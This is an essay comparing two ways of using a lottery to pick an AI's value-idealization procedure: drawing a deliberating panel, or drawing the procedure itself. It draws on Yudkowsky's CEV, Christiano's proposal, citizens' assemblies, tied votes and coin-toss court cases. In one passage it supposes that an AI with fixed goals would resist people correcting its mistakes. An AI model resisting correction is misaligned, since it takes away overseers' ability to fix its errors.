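# Choosing an AI's value-idealization procedure by lot: drawing the people who decide or drawing the procedure itself

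## What is an AI's value-idealization procedure, and how could a lottery help choose one?

An idealization procedure is a specified way of getting from the values people hold now to the values they would hold under better conditions, such as knowing more or having longer to think. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where some writers hold that what is valuable for a person depends on what that person would want under such conditions. In AI safety, it has become a practical proposal. If engineers build an AI powerful enough to reshape the world, somebody has to decide its value target, meaning the values or standard it serves. Some researchers would like the target to be people's idealized values, and the AI itself to work out what those are.

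Many procedures fit that description. They could lead to very different futures, and there is no agreed way to rank them. A lottery is one way to choose. Organisers could pick people by lot, give them time to deliberate and let them choose a procedure, or they could draw the procedure itself by lot. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these two options for AI, though political theorists, philosophers and experimenters have studied lotteries for other purposes.

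### Why a procedure instead of a list

An obvious way to give an AI values is to write them down. Developers do something close to this in constitutional AI, a training technique that steers a model with a list of principles in ordinary language. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, class such techniques as addressing the technical problem of getting given principles into a system. Deciding which principles should go in is a separate, normative problem, and choosing an idealization procedure is part of it.

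In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) argued against giving an AI a fixed list of values. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so if a programmer gives an AI ten commandments, it will have no regard for anything they leave out, even if all ten carry over perfectly. It might keep everyone from harm while taking away their liberty. He also worried that a list written now would preserve today's moral errors. People once accepted slavery as normal, and people today may be doing something that their descendants will regard with the same horror. An AI with fixed goals would resist anyone who tried to correct such mistakes.

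The alternative is called indirect normativity, a term associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, *indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

Yudkowsky explains idealization with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, and Fred would have asked for that box had he known, so giving him box A follows his request but doesn't help him. This idealization adds one fact and changes one request, and hardly anyone would object to it. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks what he would want from a superintelligent AI. A Fred who could answer would have had years of education and dropped many of the beliefs he grew up with,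 so it is far less clear that he speaks for the original Fred.

A full procedure therefore has to specify several things that are easy to miss in the diamond case. One is whose values go in, which might be those of everyone alive, only adults, or one person, and perhaps some animals. Another is what gets added, which might be plain facts, greater intelligence, or the traits people wish they had. The procedure also has to set how long the reflection lasts and in what order things come up, since order can matter. Someone who reads a powerful defence of a religion before a powerful attack on it may end up a believer, while reading them in the opposite order could make the same person a sceptic. Unless only one person's values go in, the procedure also needs a rule for what happens when the idealized people still disagree.

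### Three candidates

The best-known procedure is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. He describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and if we had also come closer to our own idea of a good person and matured in one another's company. He imagined the AI modeling each person's mind in detail and predicting how their opinions would change if it inserted new knowledge, had them think for a year, or let them grow up for another fifty years.

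Each clause of his definition addresses a different problem. "Knew more" covers the diamond case. "More the people we wished we were" covers a case in which Fred wants to kill Steve. Fred says he wants to do it because Steve is dangerous, but his real reason is hatred, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be appalled by the plan, so it would leave the killing out of what Fred wants. "Grown up farther together" is included because people form their values in company, so the model should include their influence on each other.

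Then the AI has to combine several billion results, for which Yudkowsky uses three measures. Spread is how unpredictable a person's idealized wish is, muddle is how far it contradicts itself, and distance is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today. Agreement counts for more when the wishes behind it are strong, clear and settled. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might therefore beat a mild, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted preventing something to require less agreement than bringing it about. If the wishes turned out too chaotic to read, the AI would leave the matter pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way.

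CEV is meant as a starting point, and its first output might be a completely different system that humanity would prefer. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about the combination rules while writing. Later in the same essay, he moves the rules on agreement out of the starting procedure because he fears they would make a bad initial choice too hard to undo. He would allow them back only if they caused no such problem.

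*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes Christiano's proposal, which is much more compact. One makes a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specifies an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are) the brain comes up with. The proposal is attractive because it defines the goal precisely. In this account the goal is like the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. The AI would not necessarily have to run the centuries of thought, since it might be able to estimate their result well by reasoning, although a weak AI might reason badly about something so strange. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified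 goal that would not obviously end terribly if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The remaining candidate relies on living people instead of predicted minds. They argue about values, study them and change their minds over decades or generations, while the AI keeps the world reasonably safe and avoids irreversible steps. Such proposals are often called "the long reflection". A usable version would need rules for who takes part, how long it lasts and what counts as a conclusion. Yudkowsky has some sympathy with this idea. He hoped CEV would give humanity time to grow up, and he warned that people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their predicted selves for answers. People could follow each step of a real deliberation, which would be hard with the other two candidates. But it is slow, and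 propaganda, war or the AI's own influence could distort it.

| Procedure | Whose values go in | What improves them | How it handles disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky) | All humans alive at the start | Predicted knowledge, faster thought, traits people wish they had, growing up together | Weighs strength and clarity of agreement; stops if there is too little |
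| Formalized indirect normativity (Christiano) | One modelled person | Centuries of reflection in a specified environment | Does not arise between people |
| Long deliberation | Living people and their successors | Real study and argument, in real time | Whatever rule its constitution lays down |

The procedures differ on every column, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to end in the same place.

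### Why the choice among them can look arbitrary

If there were a moral truth independent of anybody's attitudes, and people could check it, they could test idealization procedures against it, much as they can test thermometers in boiling water. The proposals appeal most to people who doubt that such a checkable truth exists. On the view philosophers call idealizing subjectivism, the right procedure's results are correct because that procedure produced them, so there is no independent standard for testing which procedure is right.

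Full information is a limited tie-breaker, even though it would leave no fact missing. Someone who knew everything would be so different from the person they started as that their wishes might carry little authority for that person. Yudkowsky says that if our distant future selves attached enormous value to cheesecake for reasons we could not understand, that would be a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, though it might be a good reason to stop people destroying any. Knowing all the facts also doesn't determine how to weigh an elegant moral theory against a stubborn intuition that conflicts with it. Two fully informed people can weigh them differently without either being wrong about the world.

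Another approach is to let people's present preferences decide. CEV includes this in its clause that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". But few people have a settled view about idealization procedures, and some may be torn between several. Present preferences can also be bad. A person might favour a procedure that never exposes their current beliefs to contrary evidence, and most of us would want to say this choice is wrong.

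Saying that people would choose a procedure better if they were idealized is circular, because the question is how to idealize them. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a nonsense word, pointing out that nobody can ask what definition of "flongy" they would choose if they were flongier. He proposes starting from something more definite, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and letting the resulting person redefine wisdom for the next round. That avoids the circle, but whoever writes the first round still decides what it contains. It also doesn't help much if people who had been through a procedure would approve of it, because a cult can win the same approval from its converts.

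Yudkowsky accepts much of this. He grants that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that different starting definitions might lead to different stable end points, each best by its own standard. He would not mind which one resulted, provided it was a good place to live, but people with more at stake in the difference may.

It is unclear how arbitrary the choice of procedure is. Some procedures are plainly bad, and nearly everybody could agree to reject them. The remaining procedures may also give many of the same answers, such as that nobody should torture animals for fun. They may even converge completely, in which case the choice among them matters little. The argument therefore supports, at most, the claim that several decent procedures with very different results could remain after all the available reasons have been considered.

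In *Democracy and lottery*, the political theorist Buchstein (2019) follows the social theorist Jon Elster in naming three cases where a lottery makes sense: absolute uncertainty, complete indifference, and options that share no common measure. Complete indifference does not fit here, since people would care enormously about the result. The case for a lottery among procedures therefore has to rest on uncertainty or on the lack of a common measure, and it fails if another decade of argument would have produced a ranking. A rival view is that when no standard settles a choice, people have to choose anyway and take responsibility for what they make of themselves. On that view, a panel of citizens has an advantage over a draw among procedures, because in a draw nobody would have chosen the procedure.

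Steingrüber and Baum make a similar point with a different argument. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could know it. Because of this uncertainty, we cannot justify an AI's principles by showing them to be correct. Democratic approaches try to fill this justificatory gap with a political justification, namely that the people affected had a say. Steingrüber and Baum list sortition, the selection of decision-makers by lot, alongside voting and deliberation as procedures that can be democratic if done correctly. They do not discuss drawing the answer itself by lot, and it is much less obvious that this could fill the same gap.

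### Two ways to use a lot, and a third to keep apart

Call one method drawing deliberators. It would go like this:

1. Organisers write a shortlist of idealization procedures, for instance the three above, each in enough detail for engineers to build.
2. They draw a panel by lot from a defined pool. The pool could be every adult on Earth or the adults of one country, with an equal chance for each.
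3. The panel hears evidence, argues, and adopts one procedure from the shortlist under a voting rule fixed in advance.
4. The developers build the AI to follow that procedure.

The other method is drawing the procedure:

1. Organisers write the same shortlist.
2. Each procedure on it gets one ticket. (Organisers could also give some procedures more tickets than others, which makes it a weighted lottery.)
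3. Somebody draws one ticket in public.
4. The same developers, under the same commitment, build the AI to follow the procedure on the ticket.

If the lottery draws deliberators, chance determines who decides, but the panel can still base its decision on reasons, to a degree that depends partly on its size. If the lottery draws the procedure itself, people use their judgement earlier, when they write the shortlist, and chance picks from it. The panel is separate from the long deliberation described above. It might meet for a few weekends, and one option it could vote for is a deliberation lasting generations.

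The comparison is fair only if the shortlist and the power to implement the result are the same for both methods. If developers could ignore the panel's verdict but had to follow the drawn ticket, that alone might explain any difference between the methods. Binding power would also be unusual for such panels, which Buchstein notes have rarely made binding decisions in practice.

Drawing up the shortlist shapes the outcome much more than picking from it. Yudkowsky considers what programmers should do if CEV gave an unacceptable result and they had to try another definition. He would allow them perhaps three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he calls it gerrymandering to go through many candidates in search of a congenial one. By the same arithmetic, a panel or an urn that picks from a shortlist of three supplies at most 1.6 bits.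 The people who cut the vast space of possible procedures down to three supplied the rest. Neither lottery affects that earlier choice, and drawing lots for it would only move the problem back a step, so at some point people have to give reasons. Buchstein similarly remarks that using a lottery to decide whether to use lotteries leads to an infinite regress.

Yudkowsky gave chance a small role. He proposed rolling thirteen six-sided dice to set the AI program's random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers a program uses to make random choices, and then auctioning the dice online. The proposal is mostly a joke, but it accompanies his serious aim of not giving people a motive to fight over the starting conditions. A fair draw among procedures might also serve that aim, although it would shift some of the fighting to which procedures make the shortlist.

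A third kind of lottery is easy to confuse with these two. Organisers could draw one person and have the AI idealize and serve that person's values. Suppose they draw a nurse called Ana. If she is drawn for a panel, she listens, argues and casts one vote, perhaps for CEV. If the panel chooses CEV, the AI serves the idealized values of all humanity, and Ana's wishes count no more than anyone else's. If she is instead drawn as the person to idealize, she makes no decision, and everyone lives with an AI that serves what a wiser Ana would want.

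This single-person draw selects an input to a procedure but leaves open which procedure to run, so it answers a different question. It could still enter the comparison unnoticed. Christiano's procedure needs one human brain, and if the shortlist included it without naming a person, someone might propose choosing the person by lot. To keep this draw out of the comparison, the shortlist entry would have to specify the person beforehand.

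Yudkowsky responded to a suggestion that an unusually wise minority might be a better source of values to idealize than humanity as a whole. He thought that weighting people by wisdom smacked of disenfranchisement, and that programmers who wrote their own test of wisdom would be taking over the world by proxy. Drawing one person by fair lot avoids the second objection, because no programmer picks the winner. But it strengthens the first, because everyone else in the world would have no part in the value target.

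### What to ask of each method

Three tests separate drawing deliberators from drawing the procedure.

A way of choosing passes the test of legitimacy if it gives the result the moral standing to be imposed on people who disagree with it, whether or not they believe it does. It passes the test of reasons if anyone can say why this procedure won rather than another on the shortlist, which philosophers call giving a contrastive reason. It passes the test of acceptability if the people whose favoured procedure lost could live with the outcome and how it was chosen.

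Lots have more often been used to pick people than to make decisions directly. As Buchstein recounts, the ancient Greeks drew lots for public office, Genoa filled seats on its city council by lot from the 12th century, and the recent revival of political lotteries has mostly concerned selecting citizens for deliberative panels. People tend to distrust drawing the decision itself, perhaps because it looks like a way to avoid arguing about it.

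## What has been decided by drawing people, and what by drawing the outcome?

Most arguments for political lotteries assume that the lot picks a person. Buchstein lists five general arguments for using lotteries in politics but does not sort them by what is drawn, though several of them no longer work when the lot picks an idealization procedure instead of a person.

### Five arguments for lotteries

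The decision argument rests on Elster's three cases, in which people have no good reason to prefer any of the options. Buchstein's example is a coin toss after a tied vote for a political office. He follows Elster in saying that anyone who still insists on a reasoned decision is irrational for refusing to accept that reasoning has limits. The argument applies to drawing both people and outcomes, and it is the main argument for drawing the procedure. It gives little support to drawing deliberators, since the reason for drawing a citizens' panel is never that the organizers could not decide which citizens were best.

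The equality argument is that a lottery treats everyone in it alike, since each has the same chance. This suits drawing a panel. If the pool is every adult on Earth, a nurse and a head of state are equally likely to be drawn. Equality is harder to define when the tickets are procedures. Suppose there are three on the shortlist, and four billion people favour one of them while four thousand favour another. With one ticket per procedure, everyone has the same one-in-three chance of getting their favourite, but the four billion have no more influence on the draw than the four thousand. If tickets were given out in proportion to support, everyone would have equal influence, but their chances of getting their favourite would be very unequal. Buchstein's version of the argument does not help to choose between these, because he has in mind lotteries in which the participants themselves hold the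 tickets.

Buchstein's representativity argument is that a large enough body chosen by lot will roughly mirror the population, or at least bring in more kinds of experience than an elected one. He says a 12-member jury is too small for this. The argument doesn't apply to drawing outcomes, because a shortlist of three procedures isn't a sample of anything.

The efficiency argument for lotteries is that they never end in deadlock and use very few resources. Buchstein puts deliberation and consensus at the opposite end of the efficiency scale, so drawing a panel that then deliberates gives up most of this advantage, while drawing the procedure itself keeps it. But efficiency should not count for much here, because a few weekends of a panel's time matters very little compared with what depends on an AI's value target.

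The last argument is that lotteries make corruption harder. If nobody knows in advance who will hold a post, nobody can bribe that person or spend years cultivating them. Buchstein bases his proposals mostly on efficiency and preventing corruption. He would have the European Parliament draw its committee members by lot within each party's share of seats, and draw its committee chairs by lot too, to break up the standing ties between members and lobbyists. He accepts much of the criticism of panels that make binding decisions, and now defends them only for two exceptional cases, members' pay and the rules for electing them, because parliamentarians have a personal stake in both. A company that chose the value target for its own AI would have a similar conflict of interest, and so would a government that expected to control the AI. So the anti-corruption argument may support a panel here even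 for people who dislike panels in general.

It supports drawing the procedure too, since nobody can bribe an urn, although they can still bribe whoever writes the shortlist.

### Drawing people: Athens and the jury

Ancient Athens filled its Council of 500 and most of its public offices by lot, and it drew its jurors from a yearly pool of 6,000 citizens. Buchstein finds that people in the ancient sources valued the lot mainly because it prevented rivalry and cheating, and he thinks writers exaggerate when they present it, as they often do, as the purest form of democratic equality. Aristotle describes a draw for jurors in which even the man who put the tickets into the columns was chosen by lot, so that nobody could rig the process by always holding that job. Officials then assigned cases to juries by lot, so that no litigant could arrange to have the jury he wanted. The city of Heraea switched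 from electing its magistrates to drawing them because the electors kept choosing their own partisans.

The *Rhetoric to Alexander*, a fourth-century treatise, recommends that democracies fill the less important offices, which were most of them, by lot and the important ones by election. Athens elected its generals. Choosing an AI's idealization procedure would be about as important as any task a public body could have, so an Athenian might well have wanted an election for it. But Athenian juries were drawn by lot and had enormous power. They could condemn a man to death, as they did Socrates, and strike down decrees of the assembly. The city trusted them partly because they were large, often with 501 members, and because the jurors, once drawn, decided the verdict by vote.

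Buchstein adds that a lottery is democratic only if everyone in it has the same number of lots and the pool includes every member of the political community. If only some citizens can be drawn, the lottery is an instrument of oligarchy, however fair the draw. By his standard, if an AI would affect everybody, a panel of adults from one country would be democratic for that country but an oligarchy with respect to the rest of the world.

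The modern trial jury is the closest working model of drawing the people who decide. Officials summon people at random, usually from a list such as the electoral roll. The jurors hear evidence, argue in private, and choose from a short list of verdicts that other people wrote, such as guilty of murder, guilty of manslaughter, or not guilty. They follow a voting rule set before the trial. Their verdict binds the court, and in most common-law countries they do not have to explain it.

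A jury mostly decides what happened and whether it meets a legal standard, whereas a panel choosing an idealization procedure would be choosing the standard. Juries also operate with safeguards, since lawyers can challenge jurors, judges exclude misleading evidence, and a higher court can overturn a conviction. It is hard to see what could overturn a panel's choice once an AI had begun reshaping the world according to it.

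### The Irish assembly on abortion

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which gave a fetus a right to life equal to the pregnant woman's. It kept abortion illegal in nearly all circumstances, and for decades most politicians avoided reopening the subject. In 2016 the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, set up a Citizens' Assembly with 99 members and a chair, the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy. Parliament gave it five topics, starting with the Eighth Amendment and including climate change and the ageing population.

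The Assembly's members are often called randomly selected, though the method was closer to the quota sampling that pollsters use. A polling company, RED C, sent recruiters door to door to find a group that matched the electorate in sex, age, region and social class. People could join only if a recruiter came to their door, and they could refuse. In 2018 it emerged that one recruiter had enlisted seven replacement members through personal contacts. They joined after the Assembly had finished with abortion, so they did not affect those votes, but the episode shows how much a panel's claim to be a fair sample depends on recruiters doing routine work properly.

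The Assembly spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. Members heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, listened to recordings of women describing their own experiences, and discussed the issue at small tables with trained facilitators. In secret ballots, 87% voted against keeping the Eighth Amendment unchanged, 56% preferred replacing or amending it over deleting it, and 57% wanted the constitution to state explicitly that parliament could legislate on abortion. In a further vote, 64% said that abortion should be lawful without restriction as to reason, at least early in pregnancy. Many observers had expected more cautious recommendations.

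These votes were not binding. The government had promised to respond to every recommendation in parliament and to give a timetable for any referendum it accepted. A committee of members from both houses then studied the subject for several months. It recommended repeal and backed lawful abortion without restriction as to reason up to 12 weeks. The government asked voters to replace the old text with a statement that parliament could regulate abortion by law, which was close to what the Assembly had recommended. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted yes on a turnout of about 64%. Parliament passed a law with the 12-week limit that December.

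The public's 66% is close to the Assembly's 64%. The two figures answer different questions, so the match is only rough, but five weekends of deliberation had evidently not moved the members' views far from the public's. Supporters of citizens' assemblies often cite the Irish case for this reason. It is weaker evidence for drawing deliberators as defined here, because in that method the panel makes the final choice. In Ireland the members made a recommendation, elected politicians worked on it, and the whole electorate decided. People who disagreed with the Assembly could vote no, and about a third of voters did. The Irish case doesn't show how those voters would have reacted if 99 strangers had changed the constitution on their own.

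### Drawing the outcome: a tied parliament

The most substantial modern example of drawing the outcome is the Swedish parliament, the Riksdag. In the election of September 1973, the Social Democrats and Communists together won 175 seats, and the three parties to their right, the Centre, Liberals and Conservatives, also won 175. A tied roll call in the Riksdag was decided by lot (Petersson 1974, *The 1973 General Election in Sweden*). Olof Palme's Social Democratic government stayed in office, and for three years any vote on strict bloc lines would be settled this way.

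The rule already existed fourteen years earlier, when Konstitutionsutskottet (1959), the Riksdag's committee on the constitution, dealt with it. At that time, the Speaker put a yes slip and a no slip into an urn, and a member drew one. Some Swedish politicians disliked the practice long before it could decide whether a government's programme passed. A member named Bengtson had moved that the commission revising the constitution should find ways to make drawing lots unnecessary wherever possible.

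The parties nonetheless took the 1973 result fairly calmly. Only the Conservatives demanded a new election. The Liberals, who had just suffered the worst result in their history, avoided attacking the government that autumn, and the Centre party decided to wait and see. Petersson, writing before the new session began, thought that "lottery rule" could not last. He expected the government either to call an election or to seek support from the Liberals or the Centre.

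To gain support, Palme negotiated agreements on taxation in the Haga rounds, first with the Liberals and later with the Centre party as well. From the 1976 election onwards, the Riksdag had 349 seats instead of 350, so two blocs could no longer tie when all their members were present.

This episode suggests that a modern democracy can settle serious legislation by lot without a constitutional crisis, at least when the rule is old and everyone knew about it before the election. But the politicians treated drawing lots as a defect. They bargained to avoid relying on it, then changed the number of seats so that it would hardly ever be needed again.

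There is also a more favourable way to read the bargaining. A party with an even chance of losing has reason to accept a compromise it would refuse if it expected to win, and so do its opponents. If the supporters of three idealization procedures knew that a draw was coming on a fixed date, some of them might prefer to agree on a fourth that they could all accept. The Swedish case fits this account but doesn't establish it, because Sweden has had many minority governments without a tied chamber, and they had to negotiate too.

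### Ties in elections and football

Tied elections settled by lot mix the two kinds of lottery, since the lot picks a person but voters care about the policies that come with them. In a 2017 election for the Virginia House of Delegates, the Republican David Yancey and the Democrat Shelly Simonds finished with 11,608 votes each after a recount and a court dispute over a single ballot. Officials put each name in a film canister, put both canisters in a bowl, and drew Yancey's, which gave the Republicans a 51–49 majority in the chamber. Many people found the procedure absurd, but Yancey took his seat, and Simonds beat him in the next election.

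Football also used to settle ties by coin toss. Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, give the example of the 1968 European championship semi-final between Italy and the Soviet Union, which was still level after extra time. Italy won the toss and went on to win the tournament. According to Keren and Teigen, people so disliked seeing chance decide an important match that penalty kicks replaced the coin. They suggest that nobody minds the coin toss still used before kick-off because it has almost no effect on the result.

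A penalty shoot-out also involves a lot of luck, since the goalkeeper guesses which way to dive and a good team often loses. But the players produce the result by doing something related to football. If that explains why people prefer penalties, it counts in favour of drawing a panel rather than drawing the procedure itself, even if the panel's decision depends heavily on who was drawn.

### Judges and juries who tossed a coin

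Courts have treated coin tosses much more harshly. Keren and Teigen describe two American cases. In Michigan, a Wayne County judge flipped a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's Supreme Court publicly reprimanded the judge and said that public trust in the judiciary had suffered. In New York City, a judge was censured for flipping a coin to choose between jail sentences of 20 and 30 days.

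The judge's critics in the New York case objected to how he chose the sentence, not to the sentence itself. If he had thought for a minute and said 30 days, or 20, there would probably have been no case. Keren and Teigen note that a judge's private reasoning might sometimes be no more than a mental coin flip, and that the community still wants rulings to look reasoned. That wish may be hypocritical, but it is also sensible, because a judge who has to defend a sentence will at least notice when he has no reasons for it.

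Jurors have done the same thing. In Louisville, Kentucky, in 2000, jurors who could not agree whether Phillip Givens was guilty of murder or manslaughter flipped a coin and convicted him of murder. The trial judge threw out the conviction when he learned of it. California's penal code lists a verdict "decided by lot" among the grounds for a new trial. But in an English case of 1785, *Vaise v Delaval*, Lord Mansfield refused to hear jurors' sworn statements that they had tossed up for the verdict, and American federal courts still mostly refuse testimony from jurors about how they deliberated. So a verdict reached by coin toss can survive if only the jurors saw it. Courts refuse this testimony to protect the secrecy and finality of verdicts, not because they approve of deciding by coin toss.

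### What separates the accepted draws from the condemned ones

An obvious guess is that people accept a lottery once argument has run out. The cases only partly bear this out.

| Case | Had argument or play run its course? | Did a rule provide for the draw? | What else could have happened? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied votes in the Riksdag | Yes | Yes | The proposal fails | The results stood; an odd number of seats made ties rare |
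| Tied Virginia election | Yes | Yes | A new election | The result stood |
| 1968 football semi-final | Yes | Yes | A replay | The result stood; penalties replaced the coin |
| Michigan custody dispute | Unclear | No | The judge decides | Public reprimand |
| New York jail sentence | Unclear | No | The judge decides | Censure |
| Louisville murder trial | Largely | No | A mistrial and a new jury | The judge threw out the conviction |

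The Louisville jurors had argued and failed to agree, so they had as much reason as the members of the Riksdag to say that further argument was pointless, but their verdict still did not stand. In all six cases, whether people accepted the result matched whether a rule had provided for the draw in advance. With such a rule, people know what they are agreeing to before they know whom the draw will favour, and they have no reason to suspect that somebody proposed a coin toss because they expected to lose the argument.

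But an advance rule can't be the whole explanation. If a legislature passed a law telling judges to flip coins in close custody cases, many parents would still object. Judges have a duty to weigh the case, and the parties came to court for that. Members of parliament also have a duty to deliberate, but by the time they tie, they have carried it out. Each has taken a position and voted, and the lot only decides between two sides with equal support.

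The column on alternatives may matter more for AI. When a jury cannot agree, the law already says what happens: the judge declares a mistrial, and the prosecution may try again. The Louisville jury used a coin instead, to the detriment of a man facing a murder conviction. The Riksdag had a harder problem. It could have adopted a rule that tied proposals fail, as many parliaments do, but this would have favoured whichever side preferred the existing law.

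Choosing an idealization procedure could resemble either case, depending on whether the choice can wait. If developers can safely postpone the decision, people who still disagree are like a hung jury, and the natural response is to keep arguing or to start again with a new panel. A draw would cut that process short. If postponing means that somebody else builds a powerful AI with a worse value target, or that one group gets its way by default, the case is more like a tied parliament, because waiting isn't neutral. Advocates of drawing the procedure therefore have to show both that argument has run out and that delay is harmful.

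Each position in the Riksdag's draws had the support of half the elected members, while a shortlist of procedures could include one that hardly anyone wants. The next parliament could also reverse a bad result on a tax bill, and Virginia's voters could choose again after two years. An AI's value target might be much harder to change, so the mild reaction to these draws is a poor guide to how people would react to drawing an AI's procedure by lot.

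### What AI developers have tried with sampled people

Some AI developers have asked samples of the public how their systems should behave. The best-known exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. On the online platform Polis, about 1,000 American adults submitted 1,127 short statements about what rules a chatbot should follow and cast 38,252 votes on one another's statements. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with wide support, and rewrote them as principles for constitutional AI training.

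They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution that Anthropic's staff had written. The two documents overlapped by roughly half. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias across nine categories, including age and disability.

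A survey company recruited the participants to match American adults on age, sex, income and region, rather than drawing them by lot, and screened out those who knew nothing about AI. They could vote on statements in Polis but not reply to them, so they did not deliberate as the Irish members did. Their output did not bind Anthropic, which kept its own constitution for its products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it did adopt a principle of its choosing from the exercise, about disability rights.

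Developers commonly tune language models on the ratings of people who compare pairs of answers, and these raters often don't resemble the wider public. A 2026 paper on sortition-weighted preference training tested two ways to correct for this. One was to draw a panel of raters by lottery with demographic quotas, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, and train only on the panel's ratings. The other was to keep everyone's ratings but weight each rater by their chance of being on such a panel. The researchers compared both with ordinary unweighted training by how well the resulting models' answers fitted principles that a representative American sample had endorsed. The panel version did best, followed by the weighted version.

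This experiment did draw people at random, but from people who had already volunteered to rate chatbot answers, and it used their recorded judgements. Nobody was summoned, heard evidence or argued with another member. It found that a balanced sample of raters produces a model that better fits a balanced sample's principles, which is useful to know but not very surprising. It doesn't show whether a panel would choose well between complicated proposals its members had never seen before, which drawn deliberators would have to do.

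In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank alternative model answers and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants largely agreed with the Spec. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted only some of them. Here too, the company recruited a sample instead of holding a draw, and it kept the decision for itself. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a more deliberative process, in which about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed in small online groups how AI chatbots should treat their users. Meta had no obligation to follow their views.

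Public bodies and charities have come closer to a proper draw. In 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, it convened 60 people chosen by lot to deliberate on AI over several weekends and present their views to politicians. In Britain, a People's Panel on AI with 11 randomly selected members followed the public events around the government's 2023 AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. Both panels only advised, which may have affected how hard their members worked, since the studies that Buchstein cites found that panel members care a good deal whether anyone in charge will use their results.

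All these exercises asked people how AI systems should behave now, or how governments should regulate them. None asked a panel to choose between ways of idealizing human values, which is harder. Anyone who has used a chatbot can say whether it should give medical advice, but a panel choosing between coherent extrapolated volition and a century of real debate would first need to understand both procedures. Nobody has tested whether a few weekends are enough for that.

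It appears that no one has drawn an AI's value target or its idealization procedure by lot, or published a proposal to do so. Yudkowsky's dice would only have set a program's random seeds. The closest proposal is in a 2025 paper by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, which deals with a problem in preference training. Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose that most people prefer answer A to answer B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. Then no answer is preferred by a majority to both of the others, and training that gives each answer a single score can't represent the cycle.

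A maximal lottery instead gives each answer a probability, set so that no fixed answer would, on average, win a majority vote against one drawn at random from the lottery. If the three majorities in the circle are equally large, each answer gets a probability of one third, and if one answer beats all the others, it gets a probability of one. The model then produces its answers with these probabilities.

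This does use chance where a ranking has failed, as in Buchstein's decision argument. But a draw among idealization procedures would happen once, while the model draws again in each conversation, so people who dislike one answer may get the one they prefer next time, and the shares even out over many conversations.

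## How much is left to chance under each method?

Suppose the shortlist has two procedures, A (perhaps coherent extrapolated volition) and B (perhaps a long deliberation), and 60% of the public prefers A. If organisers draw from one ticket for each, A has a 50% chance of being chosen, whatever its support.

Now suppose they draw a panel instead. Assume for now that everyone is equally likely to be on it, that members vote for whatever they already favoured, and that a simple majority decides. With a panel of one, A wins if that person favours A, so its chance is 60%. With a panel of three, A needs at least two votes. The chance that all three members favour A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%, since any of the three could be the dissenter. A's total chance is therefore 64.8%.

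The same reasoning works for any odd panel size n and any level of public support p. It gives the binomial formula:

P(A wins) = the sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here k is the number of members who favour A, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n.

| How the choice is made | A's chance with 60% support | A's chance with 52% support |
|---|---|---|
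| Equal draw between A and B | 50% | 50% |
| Panel of 1 | 60% | 52% |
| Panel of 11 | 75% | 55% |
| Panel of 101 | 98% | 66% |
| Panel of 1,001 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A panel of one gives the same odds as an urn with 60 tickets for A and 40 for B. Drawing the procedure with chances equal to its public support is therefore the same as drawing a single deliberator, and adding members gradually moves the choice from luck towards majority rule. Giving A and B equal chances is like drawing a panel with no members and breaking the 0–0 tie with a coin. These results are calculated from the three assumptions above and hold only under them.

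### How large a panel has to be

A panel of 101 leaves very little to chance when support for A is 60%, but not when it is 52%. Raising A's chance of being chosen to 98% would take about 2,600 people at 52% support and about 10,500 at 51%. Each time the majority's lead halves, the panel has to be about four times as large.

Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*, prove a more general version of this. The panel size that guarantees an error below a chosen limit grows with the inverse square of that limit and doesn't depend on the size of the population. A panel drawn from everyone on Earth therefore needs no more members than one drawn from Ireland, though it would be much harder to assemble.

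Some choices lie along a continuous scale, such as where to put a building that everybody wants nearby. The chance that a random panel picks a very bad location falls exponentially as the panel grows, so each tenfold reduction in that risk takes the same number of extra members. Some choices about idealization also lie on a scale, such as how many years the reflection should last. Organisers would leave less to chance if they let a panel set the number instead of having it choose between 50 years and 5,000.

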